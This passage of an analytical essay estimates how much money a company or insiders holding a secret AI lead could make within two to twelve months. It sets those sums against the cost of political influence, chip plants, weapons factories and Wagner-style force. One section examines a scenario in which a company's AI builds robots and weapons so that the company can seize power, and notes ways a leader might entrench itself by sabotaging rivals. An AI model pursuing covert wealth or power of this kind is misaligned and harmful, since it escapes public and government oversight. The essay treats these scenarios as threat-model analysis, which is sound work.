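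The cryptocurrency industry's experience is more encouraging for donors. Its super PAC network, Fairshake, which was the model for Leading the Future, spent heavily in 2024 and took credit for the defeat of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator critical of the industry. In July 2025, Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar. Trump also supported the law, so Fairshake can claim only part of the credit.

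The industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, and he won anyway. A Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed losing candidates. A donor can raise its win rate by backing favourites, so the rate shows little about influence.

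### What research finds money can do

Election results are poor evidence of what campaign money achieves, because donors give more to strong candidates and close races. Field experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which voters a campaign contacts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 40 such experiments and added nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact months before the vote sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded. Campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, probably because voters there cannot simply choose their usual party.

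Fairshake's record fits this pattern. White finds that crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries, $30.8 million of it backing winners, whereas Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general election races. But money can fail in primaries too. Republicans and their allies spent more than $100 million trying to help Senator John Cornyn beat Paxton in the Texas primary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Midterm Countdown* (2026).

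Kalla and Broockman measured persuasion, so their result doesn't cover turnout, the main purpose of America PAC. It also rests on few experiments with television. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied results from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties that received different amounts of advertising. They found that advertising persuades voters, with a much larger effect in lower-level races than in presidential ones. A donor might therefore get more for $10 million in a race for state attorney general than in a race for president.

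Other researchers have studied whether money changes what politicians do. Federal decisions are worth trillions of dollars, yet all campaigns for federal office in 2000 together spent only about $3 billion. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) argued that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics rather than as an investment. They reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress, and three quarters of the results showed either no significant effect or the opposite of the expected one.

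A later experiment by Kalla and Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), suggests that small sums can still matter. They had a political group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that those attending were donors. A meeting gives donors a chance to influence details that few voters follow, though it doesn't guarantee a vote.

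*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) proposes that donations are small because groups get much of their influence from threats. A politician who fears that a group will fund an opponent may give way before the group spends anything. This would explain why Leading the Future spent $8.2 million on a single House primary. It also means that a public defeat weakens a group, since politicians then have less reason to fear it. White thinks Fairshake's losses have weakened it in this way.

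Even a tiny effect can justify the expense if the decision is valuable enough. If spending *S* raises the probability of a policy by Δ*p*, and the policy is worth *V* to the donor, the donor gains on average when

Δ*p* × *V* > *S*

Spending $100 million to influence a policy worth $10 billion pays off if it raises the probability of getting that policy by more than one percentage point. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether energy policies became law, but that the average return was still above 130 per cent. But such returns are averages over many policies, and most individual attempts fail, so a donor who needs one particular decision cannot rely on them.

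A much better AI might make persuasion cheaper. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people discussed an election with a chatbot. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were around ten points. These effects are larger than those of typical advertisements, but the participants had agreed to take part in a study. A campaign would have to persuade uninterested voters to talk to its chatbot, and an unusually persuasive chatbot would also attract rival AI developers' attention.

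### What a newly rich donor could and could not get

Political influence is the only major asset considered here that a short lead could earn enough to buy on the scale of today's largest buyers. A trading fund that made $10 billion a year would earn what Musk gave in the 2026 cycle in about 16 days at full size. Even insiders with $10 million could match Leading the Future's spending against Bores, though they could not fund a national campaign.

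General elections for Congress happen on fixed dates, two years apart. A lead that begins on a random day has a one in twelve chance of including one if it lasts two months, one in four if it lasts six and one in two if it lasts twelve. The holder could save the money for the next election, but rivals would probably have caught up by then. Spending quickly is also inefficient. Bloomberg spent his $1 billion in little more than three months and won only American Samoa. Lobbyists can start work at any time, but Congress may take years to act.

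Disclosure rules would make a secret holder's new wealth visible. Filings show the dates and amounts of gifts from the Brockmans and other donors, and journalists would ask how a little-known AI researcher could suddenly afford $50 million. The rules have a large gap, however, because some non-profits can fund super PACs without naming their own donors. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) traces $197.7 million in the four main party super PACs to such groups. But heavy spending still attracts investigation. Before election day, The Intercept reported that the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

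Opponents also respond. A simple model of a contest, from the economist Gordon Tullock, gives a side that spends *x* against an opponent's *y* a probability of winning of

*p* = *x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)

where *r* is how strongly money affects the result. If *r* is 1 and both sides have $100 million, a donor who adds $100 million to one side raises its chance from 50 to 67 per cent. If *r* is 0.1, closer to what the field experiments suggest, the chance rises to only 52 per cent. Either way, it returns to 50 per cent if the other side raises the same amount. Public First's parent group took in $20 million in ten days around the Bores primary, and its organisers credited a backlash against Leading the Future's spending, as Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports.

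Politicians who win with a donor's help need not stay loyal to the donor. A contract to exchange money for an official decision would be bribery, so no court would enforce it. Donors also have little leverage over a president who cannot run again. Musk made the largest donation, held a government office and had regular access to Trump, but he still could not stop a bill he opposed.

To keep its influence after the lead ended, the holder would have to turn it into something politicians could not easily reverse, such as a federal law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which generally requires support from both parties, so laws are hard both to pass and to repeal.

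## Chip plants, drone factories and the Wagner Group: the price of physical assets and force

A factory remains its owner's property after an AI lead ends, whereas a politician's support can disappear suddenly. But a factory needs suppliers, customers and government permits, and the most valuable kinds take years to build. A group of chip plants in Arizona, a weapons factory in Ohio and a Russian mercenary company show roughly what productive capacity and armed force cost.

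For comparison, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the United States spent $997 billion on its military in 2024 and Taiwan spent about $16.5 billion. It estimates that Russia spent $109 billion in 2023.

### TSMC's chip plants in Arizona

In 2020, TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced American chip plant. Its planned investment there has since grown from $12 billion to $265 billion. At the groundbreaking for the fifth plant on 4 December 2026, Donald Trump put the total at $365 billion. He had evidently counted a $100 billion pledge from July twice (Reuters, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026).

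Even the lower figure is a planned total, most of which TSMC has not yet spent. TechSpot reports that the company has given no timetable for the latest $100 billion and that the pace of building will depend on demand. One plant for the most advanced chips costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip, slightly less than Colossus 2 has cost so far. One such plant would cost about 3 per cent of US military spending, but one and a half to two times Taiwan's. TSMC expects to invest up to $64 billion worldwide in 2026. At that rate, the Arizona plans would take up its entire budget for four years.

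Construction of TSMC's first Arizona plant began in April 2021, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*. Builders finished the shell by mid-2022, and TSMC started moving in equipment that December. Installing the equipment normally takes about a year, but TSMC could not find enough skilled workers in Arizona. Its chairman said it might have to fly in engineers from Taiwan (Fortune, 2023). Volume production began in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction started. TSMC told Ars Technica that such a plant typically takes two and a half to three years (*TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*).

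The shell took little more than a year of that time. Even if it had gone up in a week, the first chips would still have taken more than two years, because installing and adjusting the machines takes so long.

Demand from rich customers can speed up a new chip plant, but only a little. A schedule from the US government agency NIST had TSMC's second Arizona plant starting production in 2028. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in January that TSMC had moved the date to the second half of 2027 because its American customers wanted chips sooner. Builders have finished the building, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, wrote in July that the equipment would start arriving in the last quarter of the year. The fifth plant has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

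The owner of a chip plant would still depend on other companies and governments. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits on the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides which countries it may sell them to. Most of the other equipment comes from a handful of American and Japanese companies. TSMC's engineers in Taiwan develop the manufacturing processes, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese government intends to keep the most advanced technology there. Once all the announced Arizona plants are complete, they will hold around 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

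### Anduril's factory in Ohio

Weapons factories can be much cheaper. Anduril, an American company founded in 2017, makes drones and other autonomous weapons. In January 2025 it announced Arsenal-1, a factory of up to five million square feet near Columbus, Ohio, costing nearly $1 billion. It planned to start production in July 2026, 18 months later, and to employ about 4,000 people there within a decade.

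The US military spends $1 billion about every nine hours. But the price of a factory doesn't include the weapons it makes, and most of a defence budget pays for things a factory can't provide, such as trained personnel, bases, fuel and maintenance.

The factory also depends on the government for its business. One of the main products planned for it is Fury, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside piloted fighters. In April 2024, nine months before Anduril announced the site, the US Air Force chose the company as one of two to develop such aircraft. Without government orders, Anduril would have few lawful customers. Selling weapons abroad requires State Department approval, manufacturing explosives requires a federal licence, and test flights require permission from aviation authorities. The government could therefore stop most of the factory's business without taking it over.

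*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects building times for factories in general to estimate how quickly manufacturers could expand if robots suddenly became very useful. The table combines its figures with those for Arsenal-1 and TSMC.

| Type of factory | Time until production starts |
|---|---|
| New factory in China, at the fastest | 6–9 months |
| New factory in China, usually | 10–12 months |
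| Converted car plant in the United States | 6–10 months |
| Arsenal-1, from announcement to planned production | 18 months |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Advanced chip plant | 2.5–3 years |

A twelve-month lead is long enough to convert an American car plant but usually too short to build a new factory in the United States. Ford took eight to ten months to switch its Louisville plant to electric vehicles, but a newcomer would probably take longer because Ford already owned the plant and had decades of experience making cars.

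### The Wagner Group

The Wagner Group was a Russian mercenary company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had grown rich from government catering contracts. It had fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries since 2014. The Kremlin long denied any connection to it, but on 27 June 2023, three days after the group's mutiny ended, Vladimir Putin said the state had fully financed it. He said the state had paid 86 billion roubles, or about $1 billion, in wages and bonuses from May 2022 to May 2023. He put insurance payments at a further 110 billion roubles.

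The wages and bonuses came to just under 1 per cent of Russia's military spending. They roughly match an earlier American estimate that Wagner was spending more than $100 million a month in Ukraine. US officials believed it had about 50,000 people there at the end of 2022, including about 40,000 convicts. That works out at about $20,000 per person. Wagner captured the city of Bakhmut with this force in May 2023, after a battle that lasted most of a year. Prigozhin said that about 20,000 of his men had died.

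Wagner took in most of those convicts in about six months, faster than anyone could build a factory. But money alone could not have achieved this. The state let Prigozhin recruit in its prisons and pardoned those who survived six months of service. It also supplied tanks, artillery and ammunition, which are not included in the sum for wages and bonuses. Prigozhin complained publicly for months that the defence ministry was withholding shells.

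In June 2023, the defence ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of them. On 23 June he launched a mutiny. His men occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without much resistance and shot down several aircraft. By his account, a column came within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. No major army unit or senior official joined him, and he called off the advance after about a day, under a deal that the president of Belarus negotiated. The ministry then took back more than 2,000 pieces of military equipment. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny.

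Wagner cost about 1 per cent of Russia's military budget, yet its mutiny came surprisingly close to Moscow, so a country's total military budget is a poor guide to how much force could threaten its government. Forethought similarly notes that some coups succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces stayed out. But Wagner existed only because the state paid, armed and tolerated it, and it lost its independence as soon as it rebelled. A newly rich AI company would have none of that support, and every US state prohibits private military units in some form.

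### The scenario of a company that builds an army

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how an AI company might seize power without soldiers or state support. In their scenario, a company's AI takes over its research and rapidly improves. The AI replaces the company's employees, first in office work and later in physical work, and invents years' worth of technology in months. Trillions of dollars from customers and investors pay for factories and for robots that can do almost any physical job. When the government moves to split up the company because it has become too dominant, the chief executive has the robots make weapons and seizes power.

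They agree that this could not happen now, because building a significant military force takes many people and a long time, and others would notice a private army and shut it down before it became a serious threat. The scenario therefore depends on several assumptions about how AI would change this.

| Assumption | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates its own development and surpasses the best weapons designers | AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic | Depends on future technology |
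| One company has a near monopoly on the strongest AI | Recent leads have lasted weeks or months | Contradicted by the recent record, unless AI speeds up only the leader's research |
| Robots can do all kinds of physical work | Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and most could do little useful work | Depends on future technology |
| The company raises trillions of dollars | Investors gave Anthropic $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026 | Contradicted by today's sums, especially for a secret lead |
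| The company builds a huge industrial base quickly | New Western factories take two years or more, and advanced chip plants even longer | Contradicted by today's build times |
| The government acts too late | Russia let Wagner grow because it needed the group in Ukraine | Depends on political choices as well as technology |

Money may be less of an obstacle than the table suggests. A company might need $1 billion, rather than trillions, to build a weapons factory. Robots could also become cheap. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production might cut this to less than $1.

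Time is a much greater obstacle. Denain and Rivière estimate that the current supply of precision gears, which humanoid robots need at their joints, would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times 2025 production, but it assumes that all the gears go into humanoids. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 million to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, after spending much of the first year building factories. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

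Even governments at war have needed years for expansions of this kind. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Drones are an exception. The world was already producing about 16 million a year in 2025, and output of the small military drones used in Ukraine, which began in small workshops, rose to more than 2 million a year. But governments drove demand for those military drones and had armies ready to use them.

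Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. They leave out superintelligent AI and robots that build more robots, both of which the scenario depends on.

### Whether factories could build more factories

Human labour limits how fast an economy can grow, because a country that doubles its factories cannot also double its workforce. Robots would remove this limit. If automated factories could produce everything needed for more automated factories, their number would grow exponentially. Let *K0* be the value of the first automated factories and τ the time they take to double. After a time *t*, their value would be

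*K*(*t*) = *K0* × 2^(*t*/τ)

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates τ from US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. It finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its output about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months. The estimate assumes no new inventions beyond AI that can do human work. Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks, which would give investors a strong reason to fund the expansion.

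Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses the case for much faster growth, with doubling every week, and the natural resources that might prevent it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* calculates how fast a single company would have to grow to own most of the world's physical capital, such as buildings and machines. If it started with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to exceed the $400 trillion that everyone else owned. The essay describes this as unlikely and predicts a doubling time of about one year soon after AI can do all human work. A later note calls faster growth more plausible, because AI might already be far beyond human level when the expansion began.

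The doubling time matters far more than the starting sum. Suppose a company already has $10 billion of fully automated factories:

| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 12 months | Time to reach $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $12 billion | $20 billion | 6.6 years |
| One month | $80 billion | $41 trillion | 6.6 months |
| One week | $82 trillion | More than the Earth could supply | 6.6 weeks |

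If factories double every year, even a twelve-month lead gives the company at most twice the capacity of a rival that starts when the lead ends. If they double every month, the company could overtake countries. No existing factory can copy itself, and nobody has evidence that factories could ever do so that fast.

The table also leaves out the time needed to build the first automated factories. Binder expects the economy to take several years to double after AI can do all human work, because it would begin with few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Davidson and MacAskill also expect an early phase in which AI directs human workers, before factories can build more factories without them. A company with a short lead would spend most of it in that phase, when it would still need workers who could refuse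 to help or report what it was building.

Binder's figure is also for an entire economy, whose industries supply one another with goods such as steel, electricity and chips. One company would have to buy whatever it didn't make itself. Forethought points out that no country can currently make advanced chips alone without a huge loss of productivity, at least in the short term. It also expects governments to have very strong reasons to intervene against a company whose industrial strength could become military power. They could start by blocking its permits and chip purchases, long before its factories could supply one another.

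## The sums for two, six and twelve months set against the costs

Factories take years to build, but a developer with a secret lead has to earn the money for them within months. The records of trading funds, software companies and contractors are enough to estimate how much it could earn in each period and compare that with the price of each asset.

### Starting capital and trading returns

Suppose a company starts trading with $10 billion, about the size of Medallion, and a few insiders start with $1 billion. Few employees have that much, but a founder or a rich backer might. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of theirs (Anthropic, 2026). Insiders with only $10 million would make a hundredth as much trading profit as those with $1 billion.

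Both groups spend the first month opening accounts, buying data and testing forecasts. After that, they earn 10 per cent a month and reinvest all of it. Medallion averaged about 4 per cent a month before fees, and Situational Awareness made about 30 per cent a month in its best half-year. Ten per cent falls between the two but is still extremely high, because it more than triples the money in a year.

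If *K0* is the starting capital, *r* the monthly return, *T* the window in months and *s* the set-up time in months, then

trading profit = *K0* × ((1 + *r*)^(*T* − *s*) − 1)

Starting with $10 billion, this calculation gives a profit of about $1 billion after two months, $6 billion after six and $19 billion after twelve. Starting with $1 billion, the profits are a tenth as large. Nearly 40 per cent of the twelve-month profit comes in the last three months.

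At 30 per cent a month, $10 billion would grow to about $179 billion in the longest window. That gain of $169 billion is more than four times Jane Street's 2025 revenue. It is also about one and a half times the $114 billion that all non-bank trading firms together earned that year, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). The fund would have to make $41 billion in the last month alone, and it would almost certainly reach the limit of its capacity before then.

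Capacity could be a problem even at 10 per cent. By the end of the year, the company's fund would be earning at a rate of $31 billion a year, three times the $10 billion that seems reasonable for a new fund, so the estimate of its twelve-month trading profit is generous. The insiders' fund would be earning only $3 billion a year by then, so capacity probably wouldn't limit it.

### The combined total

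The company also sells ten secret software products, does a tenth of Upwork's business and wins 1 per cent of India's IT services exports. The insiders sell one software product and do 1 per cent of Upwork's business. Their product starts at the same $100 million run rate as the company's products because the insiders can afford to advertise it.

The three routes share chips and capital, so adding up their separate totals would overstate the result. The combined estimate makes these corrections:

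- **Chips:** Trading uses $1 billion of compute a year for the company and $100 million for the insiders. Contract work uses about 30 per cent of its income. Its compute costs only about 24 per cent of what clients pay, but Upwork takes a fee and some payments arrive after the window closes.
- **Software costs:** Advertising, staff and customer support take half of software revenue. This is an assumption, as no company has sold software in this way.
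- **Capital:** Each group keeps 5 per cent of its starting capital out of trading to pay the bills of the other two routes until customers pay.
- **Tax:** The company pays the US federal rate of 21 per cent on its profit. The insiders pay about 40 per cent, close to the top federal rate on short-term investment gains.

| $ billion | Insiders, 2 months | Insiders, 6 months | Insiders, 12 months | Company, 2 months | Company, 6 months | Company, 12 months |
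|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading profit | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 6.1 | 18.5 |
| Software revenue | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Contract income | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total before corrections | 0.11 | 0.72 | 2.38 | 1.13 | 7.2 | 24.5 |
| Chips, software costs and capital | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 | −0.28 | −1.3 | −4.7 |
| Tax | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.77 | −0.18 | −1.2 | −4.2 |
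| Cash left | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 4.7 | 15.6 |

Trading provides at least three quarters of the total in every column. It also makes the other routes expensive for anyone short of capital, because each dollar taken out of the fund at the start costs $1.85 in lost trading profit over twelve months. A software product would have to return more than $2.85 for each dollar invested to be the better use of the money.

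Compute would be a small cost for the company. The three routes together would use about $1.3 billion of it in a year, some 3 per cent of what Anthropic was spending in late 2026. Insiders would have to rent their compute, probably at a high price. Rijo reports that Anthropic pays significantly more for compute rented at short notice than for similar compute under multi-year contracts.

Some of these corrections could be too small. State taxes would increase the amount owed, although a company with large past losses might pay less for a while. The table's figures also hold only if each fund can sell its holdings at market prices when the window closes, and Situational Awareness had to accept a discount of more than 10 per cent. The same discount on the company's $28.5 billion fund would cost it at least $2.9 billion, and more if the fund had borrowed.

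The company would also give up the money it could have made by selling the model openly. At Anthropic's fastest growth rate, that would be about $0.6 billion over two months, $7 billion over six and $14 billion over twelve, after paying for compute. The three secret routes together would bring in $0.9 billion, $5.9 billion and $19.8 billion over the same periods, before tax. Secrecy would therefore leave the company more than $1 billion worse off over six months and about $6 billion better off over twelve. If the fund could earn no more than $10 billion a year, the company would be worse off over twelve months too. Insiders give up none of the income from open sales, so they have a stronger financial reason to keep a model secret than the company does.

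### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the effect on the company's trading profit.

| $ billion | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1.0 | 6.1 | 18.5 |
| Starting capital of $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Set-up takes three months | 0 | 3.3 | 13.6 |
| Return of 4% a month | 0.4 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Return of 30% a month | 3.0 | 27 | 169 |
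| Capacity of $10 billion a year | 0.8 | 4.2 | 9.2 |

Set-up time matters most in the two-month window, where two extra months of set-up remove the whole profit. Over twelve months, the same delay removes about a quarter of it. The monthly return matters most over twelve months, where raising it from 4 to 30 per cent multiplies the profit by 31, compared with 7.5 over two months.

But a higher return only helps until the fund reaches its capacity. If the fund can make at most $10 billion a year, the company makes $9.2 billion in twelve months whether it earns 10 or 30 per cent a month. Even a limit of $100 billion a year would reduce the profit at 30 per cent a month from $169 billion to $77 billion.

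Capacity is therefore the most important input for a large AI company, because such a company has plenty of capital. According to Nolan, Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so $10 billion would be less than 7 per cent of it. But at a return of 10 per cent a month, $8.3 billion is enough to reach a capacity of $10 billion a year, and any capital beyond that would earn nothing extra.

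Starting capital matters most for insiders, who usually have too little money to reach the capacity limit, though a very high return could change this. With a capacity of $10 billion a year and a return of 30 per cent a month, insiders who started with $1 billion would make $7.7 billion in twelve months, not far below the company's $9.2 billion. Those who started with $10 million would make about $170 million.

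All these figures also assume that every month is profitable. Situational Awareness lost 67 per cent in July 2026. If the company's fund had one month that bad and earned 10 per cent in each of the other ten, it would end the year with $8.6 billion, less than it started with, whenever the bad month came. A fund that borrows less is less likely to lose that much, but it needs much better forecasts to make 10 per cent a month.

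### What the holder could afford, and when

The comparison below counts the cash left after tax but not the starting capital, which the holder could have spent without a secret lead. The insiders' $1 billion, for example, would already pay for a weapons factory.

| Purchase | Price | Can the insiders' profit pay for it? | Can the company's profit pay for it? | Can they have it within twelve months? |
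|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gigawatt of compute, bought outright | $38 billion | No (3% after twelve months) | No (41% after twelve months) | No, construction takes 1 to 3.6 years |
| A gigawatt of compute, rented for a year | $12 billion | No (10% after twelve months) | After twelve months | Only if someone has the chips to spare |
| As much as Elon Musk gave in the 2026 elections | $0.45 billion | After twelve months | After two months | Yes, if there is an election, but the result is uncertain |
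| A plant for the most advanced chips | $25–35 billion | No (about 4% after twelve months) | No (about half after twelve months) | No, construction takes 2.5 to 3 years |
| A weapons factory like Arsenal-1 | $1 billion | After twelve months | After six months | No for a new one, possibly for a converted car plant |

Political spending is the only kind of spending that a company could both afford and complete within a short window. In two months the company could make more than Musk gave in the whole 2026 election cycle. Insiders would need most of a year to make that much, but in less than six months they could make the $79 million that the AI industry's super PACs spent on congressional races. Neither the company nor the insiders could be sure of getting anything lasting for the money.

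The company could afford a weapons factory, but setting one up would take a long time. The company would have $1 billion in profit by the end of the third month. If it then bought and converted a car plant, which takes 6 to 10 months, production would start 9 to 13 months after the lead began. It could start sooner by using its own capital on the first day, but it would still need permits and government customers.

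The company would have too little money for the largest purchases, and most of it would arrive too late to build anything during the lead. Its best total, $15.6 billion, would pay for less than half a gigawatt. Used as a 20 per cent down payment, the same sum could finance about 2 GW, but the company would then owe about $16 billion a year for five years, roughly as much as it had made in its most profitable year.

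These comparisons also favor the company with the lead because they include a twelve-month window, which only GPT-4's lead has matched so far. Over two or six months, which is closer to the length of recent leads, the company's profit would be between $0.7 billion and $4.7 billion, at most about an eighth of the price of a gigawatt.

### Whether a far more capable AI would escape these limits

Every return in these estimates was earned by people or by software they designed, so the estimates are a poor guide to what a far more capable AI could earn. Medallion's researchers may have found only a small fraction of the patterns in market prices, and profit grows with the cube of the edge. Forethought expects that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a model as capable as a human expert, each able to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. Such a workforce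 might discover a new way of making money, which no estimate based on past cases can include.

Faster AI progress might lengthen the lead as well. Anthropic warned in its prospectus in November that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reports. If one company's research ran at 100 times the ordinary pace and its rivals' did not, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Forethought describes how the leader could then entrench itself. Better algorithms would let it earn more from each chip and so outbid its rivals for them, and impressive demonstrations would attract more investment. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals.

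This is a good argument against treating 10 per cent a month as a ceiling. If an AI could forecast prices far better than any trader, and other traders were slow to respond, the company might reach an annual profit of $100 billion within the first few months. The same argument is a good reason not to rule out leads of more than a year, since the record comes from a period when people did most of the research.

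Faster thinking helps much less with the other limits. Six months contain about 126 trading days however fast the AI thinks, and each day's price movements cap what it can earn. Software buyers still have to approve purchases. An AI that invented a drug would have to wait for clinical trials, and one that designed a better chip would have to wait for a factory.

Even if the lead lasted two years and capacity never became a problem, the company's trading profit at 10 per cent a month would be only about $80 billion. At that rate, reaching $1 trillion would take just over four years.

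Some of the ways to entrench a lead also conflict with secrecy. A company can't attract investors by demonstrating a model it is keeping secret, and large purchases of chips would make rivals suspicious. Forethought notes that OpenAI's announcement of o1 was enough to make similar models much easier to reproduce. A company that stayed silent wouldn't give rivals that help, but it would have to entrench its lead using only its own money.

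Other companies would have bargaining power too. ASML could demand a large share of the profits in return for its chip-printing machines. If the leader refused, ASML could wait a few months and deal with the next company to reach the same capability. ASML would lose that option only if the leader could keep its rivals behind for years or learn to make the machines itself.

### What trillions within a year would require

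One trillion dollars is about 40 times the company's twelve-month total before corrections. The table shows what it would take for each source of money to provide that much on its own.

| Source | Requirement for $1 trillion within twelve months | Closest record or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trading, from $10 billion | 52% a month for eleven months, with a profit of about $350 billion in the last | About 30% a month for half a year, from a much smaller start |
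| Software, from a run rate of $1 billion after one month | Revenue that doubles every 25 days for eleven months | Anthropic's run rate, which doubled about every two months in early 2026 |
| Contract work | About two thirds of the world's IT services for a whole year, using some $240 billion of compute (24% of what clients pay) | 1% of India's IT services exports and a tenth of Upwork |
| Selling shares | More than eight times the amount Anthropic raised in November 2026 | $117.6 billion |

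The required trading profits exceed what the American stock market could provide, since even perfect forecasts of the next day's share prices would earn an estimated $400 billion to $750 billion a year. The AI would also have to predict foreign shares, bonds and currencies, and the traders on the other side would have to keep trading with it for months despite their losses. In its last month, the fund would make three times what all non-bank trading firms combined made in 2025.

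The software requirement is even further from anything on record. By the end of the year, the run rate would be about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output. Customers everywhere would have to replace their software within weeks, at prices high enough to produce that revenue. Contract work has a more definite limit, because the company would need about six times the compute Anthropic pays for, and clients would have to hand over their systems on the first day.

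Combining routes would make each one only slightly easier. If trading, software and contract work each provided a third of the total, the fund would still have to grow by about 38 per cent a month. Software revenue would have to double about every 29 days, and contract work would have to take more than a fifth of the world's IT services.

For a secret lead to earn trillions within a year, the AI would need to be far better than people at several kinds of profitable work from the start. The lead would have to last the full year, and the company would need either enormous capacity in financial markets or customers who bought much faster than they do now. Governments, rivals and trading partners would all have to fail to react to the fastest accumulation of money in history, which is especially hard to reconcile with a secret lead. Each condition is conceivable, but they are very unlikely to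 all hold at once.

Forethought's forecast that advanced AI could bring in trillions could still be right, because it is about widely used AI rather than a secret model. It also counts investment, which can arrive much sooner than revenue.

### Money from outside investors

Investors have already supplied more money than the three secret routes would bring in. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from selling shares to the public in its November listing, and another $26.0 billion from seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The total of $117.6 billion, before fees, is almost five times what the company in the example would make in twelve months before corrections. Anthropic had announced a $65 billion funding round less than six months earlier. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after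 record IPO* (2026).

But outsiders would want evidence before investing in the holder of a secret model. Buyers of Anthropic's shares could use its public models and read its 421-page prospectus, which Williams analysed. US law also makes a company liable if its prospectus misleads investors by leaving out important facts. A company that listed its shares while hiding a far better model would find it hard to decide what to disclose.

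A private sale to a few investors would require less disclosure, but the investors with the most money are often the ones a holder would least want to tell. Google, for example, develops competing models, and Nvidia and Microsoft do business with nearly every major AI developer. A few insiders would also have the problem that their employer owns the model.

Money raised before the lead began would avoid these problems, because the company would already have it. Williams notes that by the end of June, well before its listing, Anthropic had larger cash reserves than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. The $117.6 billion from the listing alone would pay for about 3 GW of compute at $38 billion per GW. Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The $15.6 billion left from a year of secret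 trading, software and contract work would cover less than 2 per cent of that amount.
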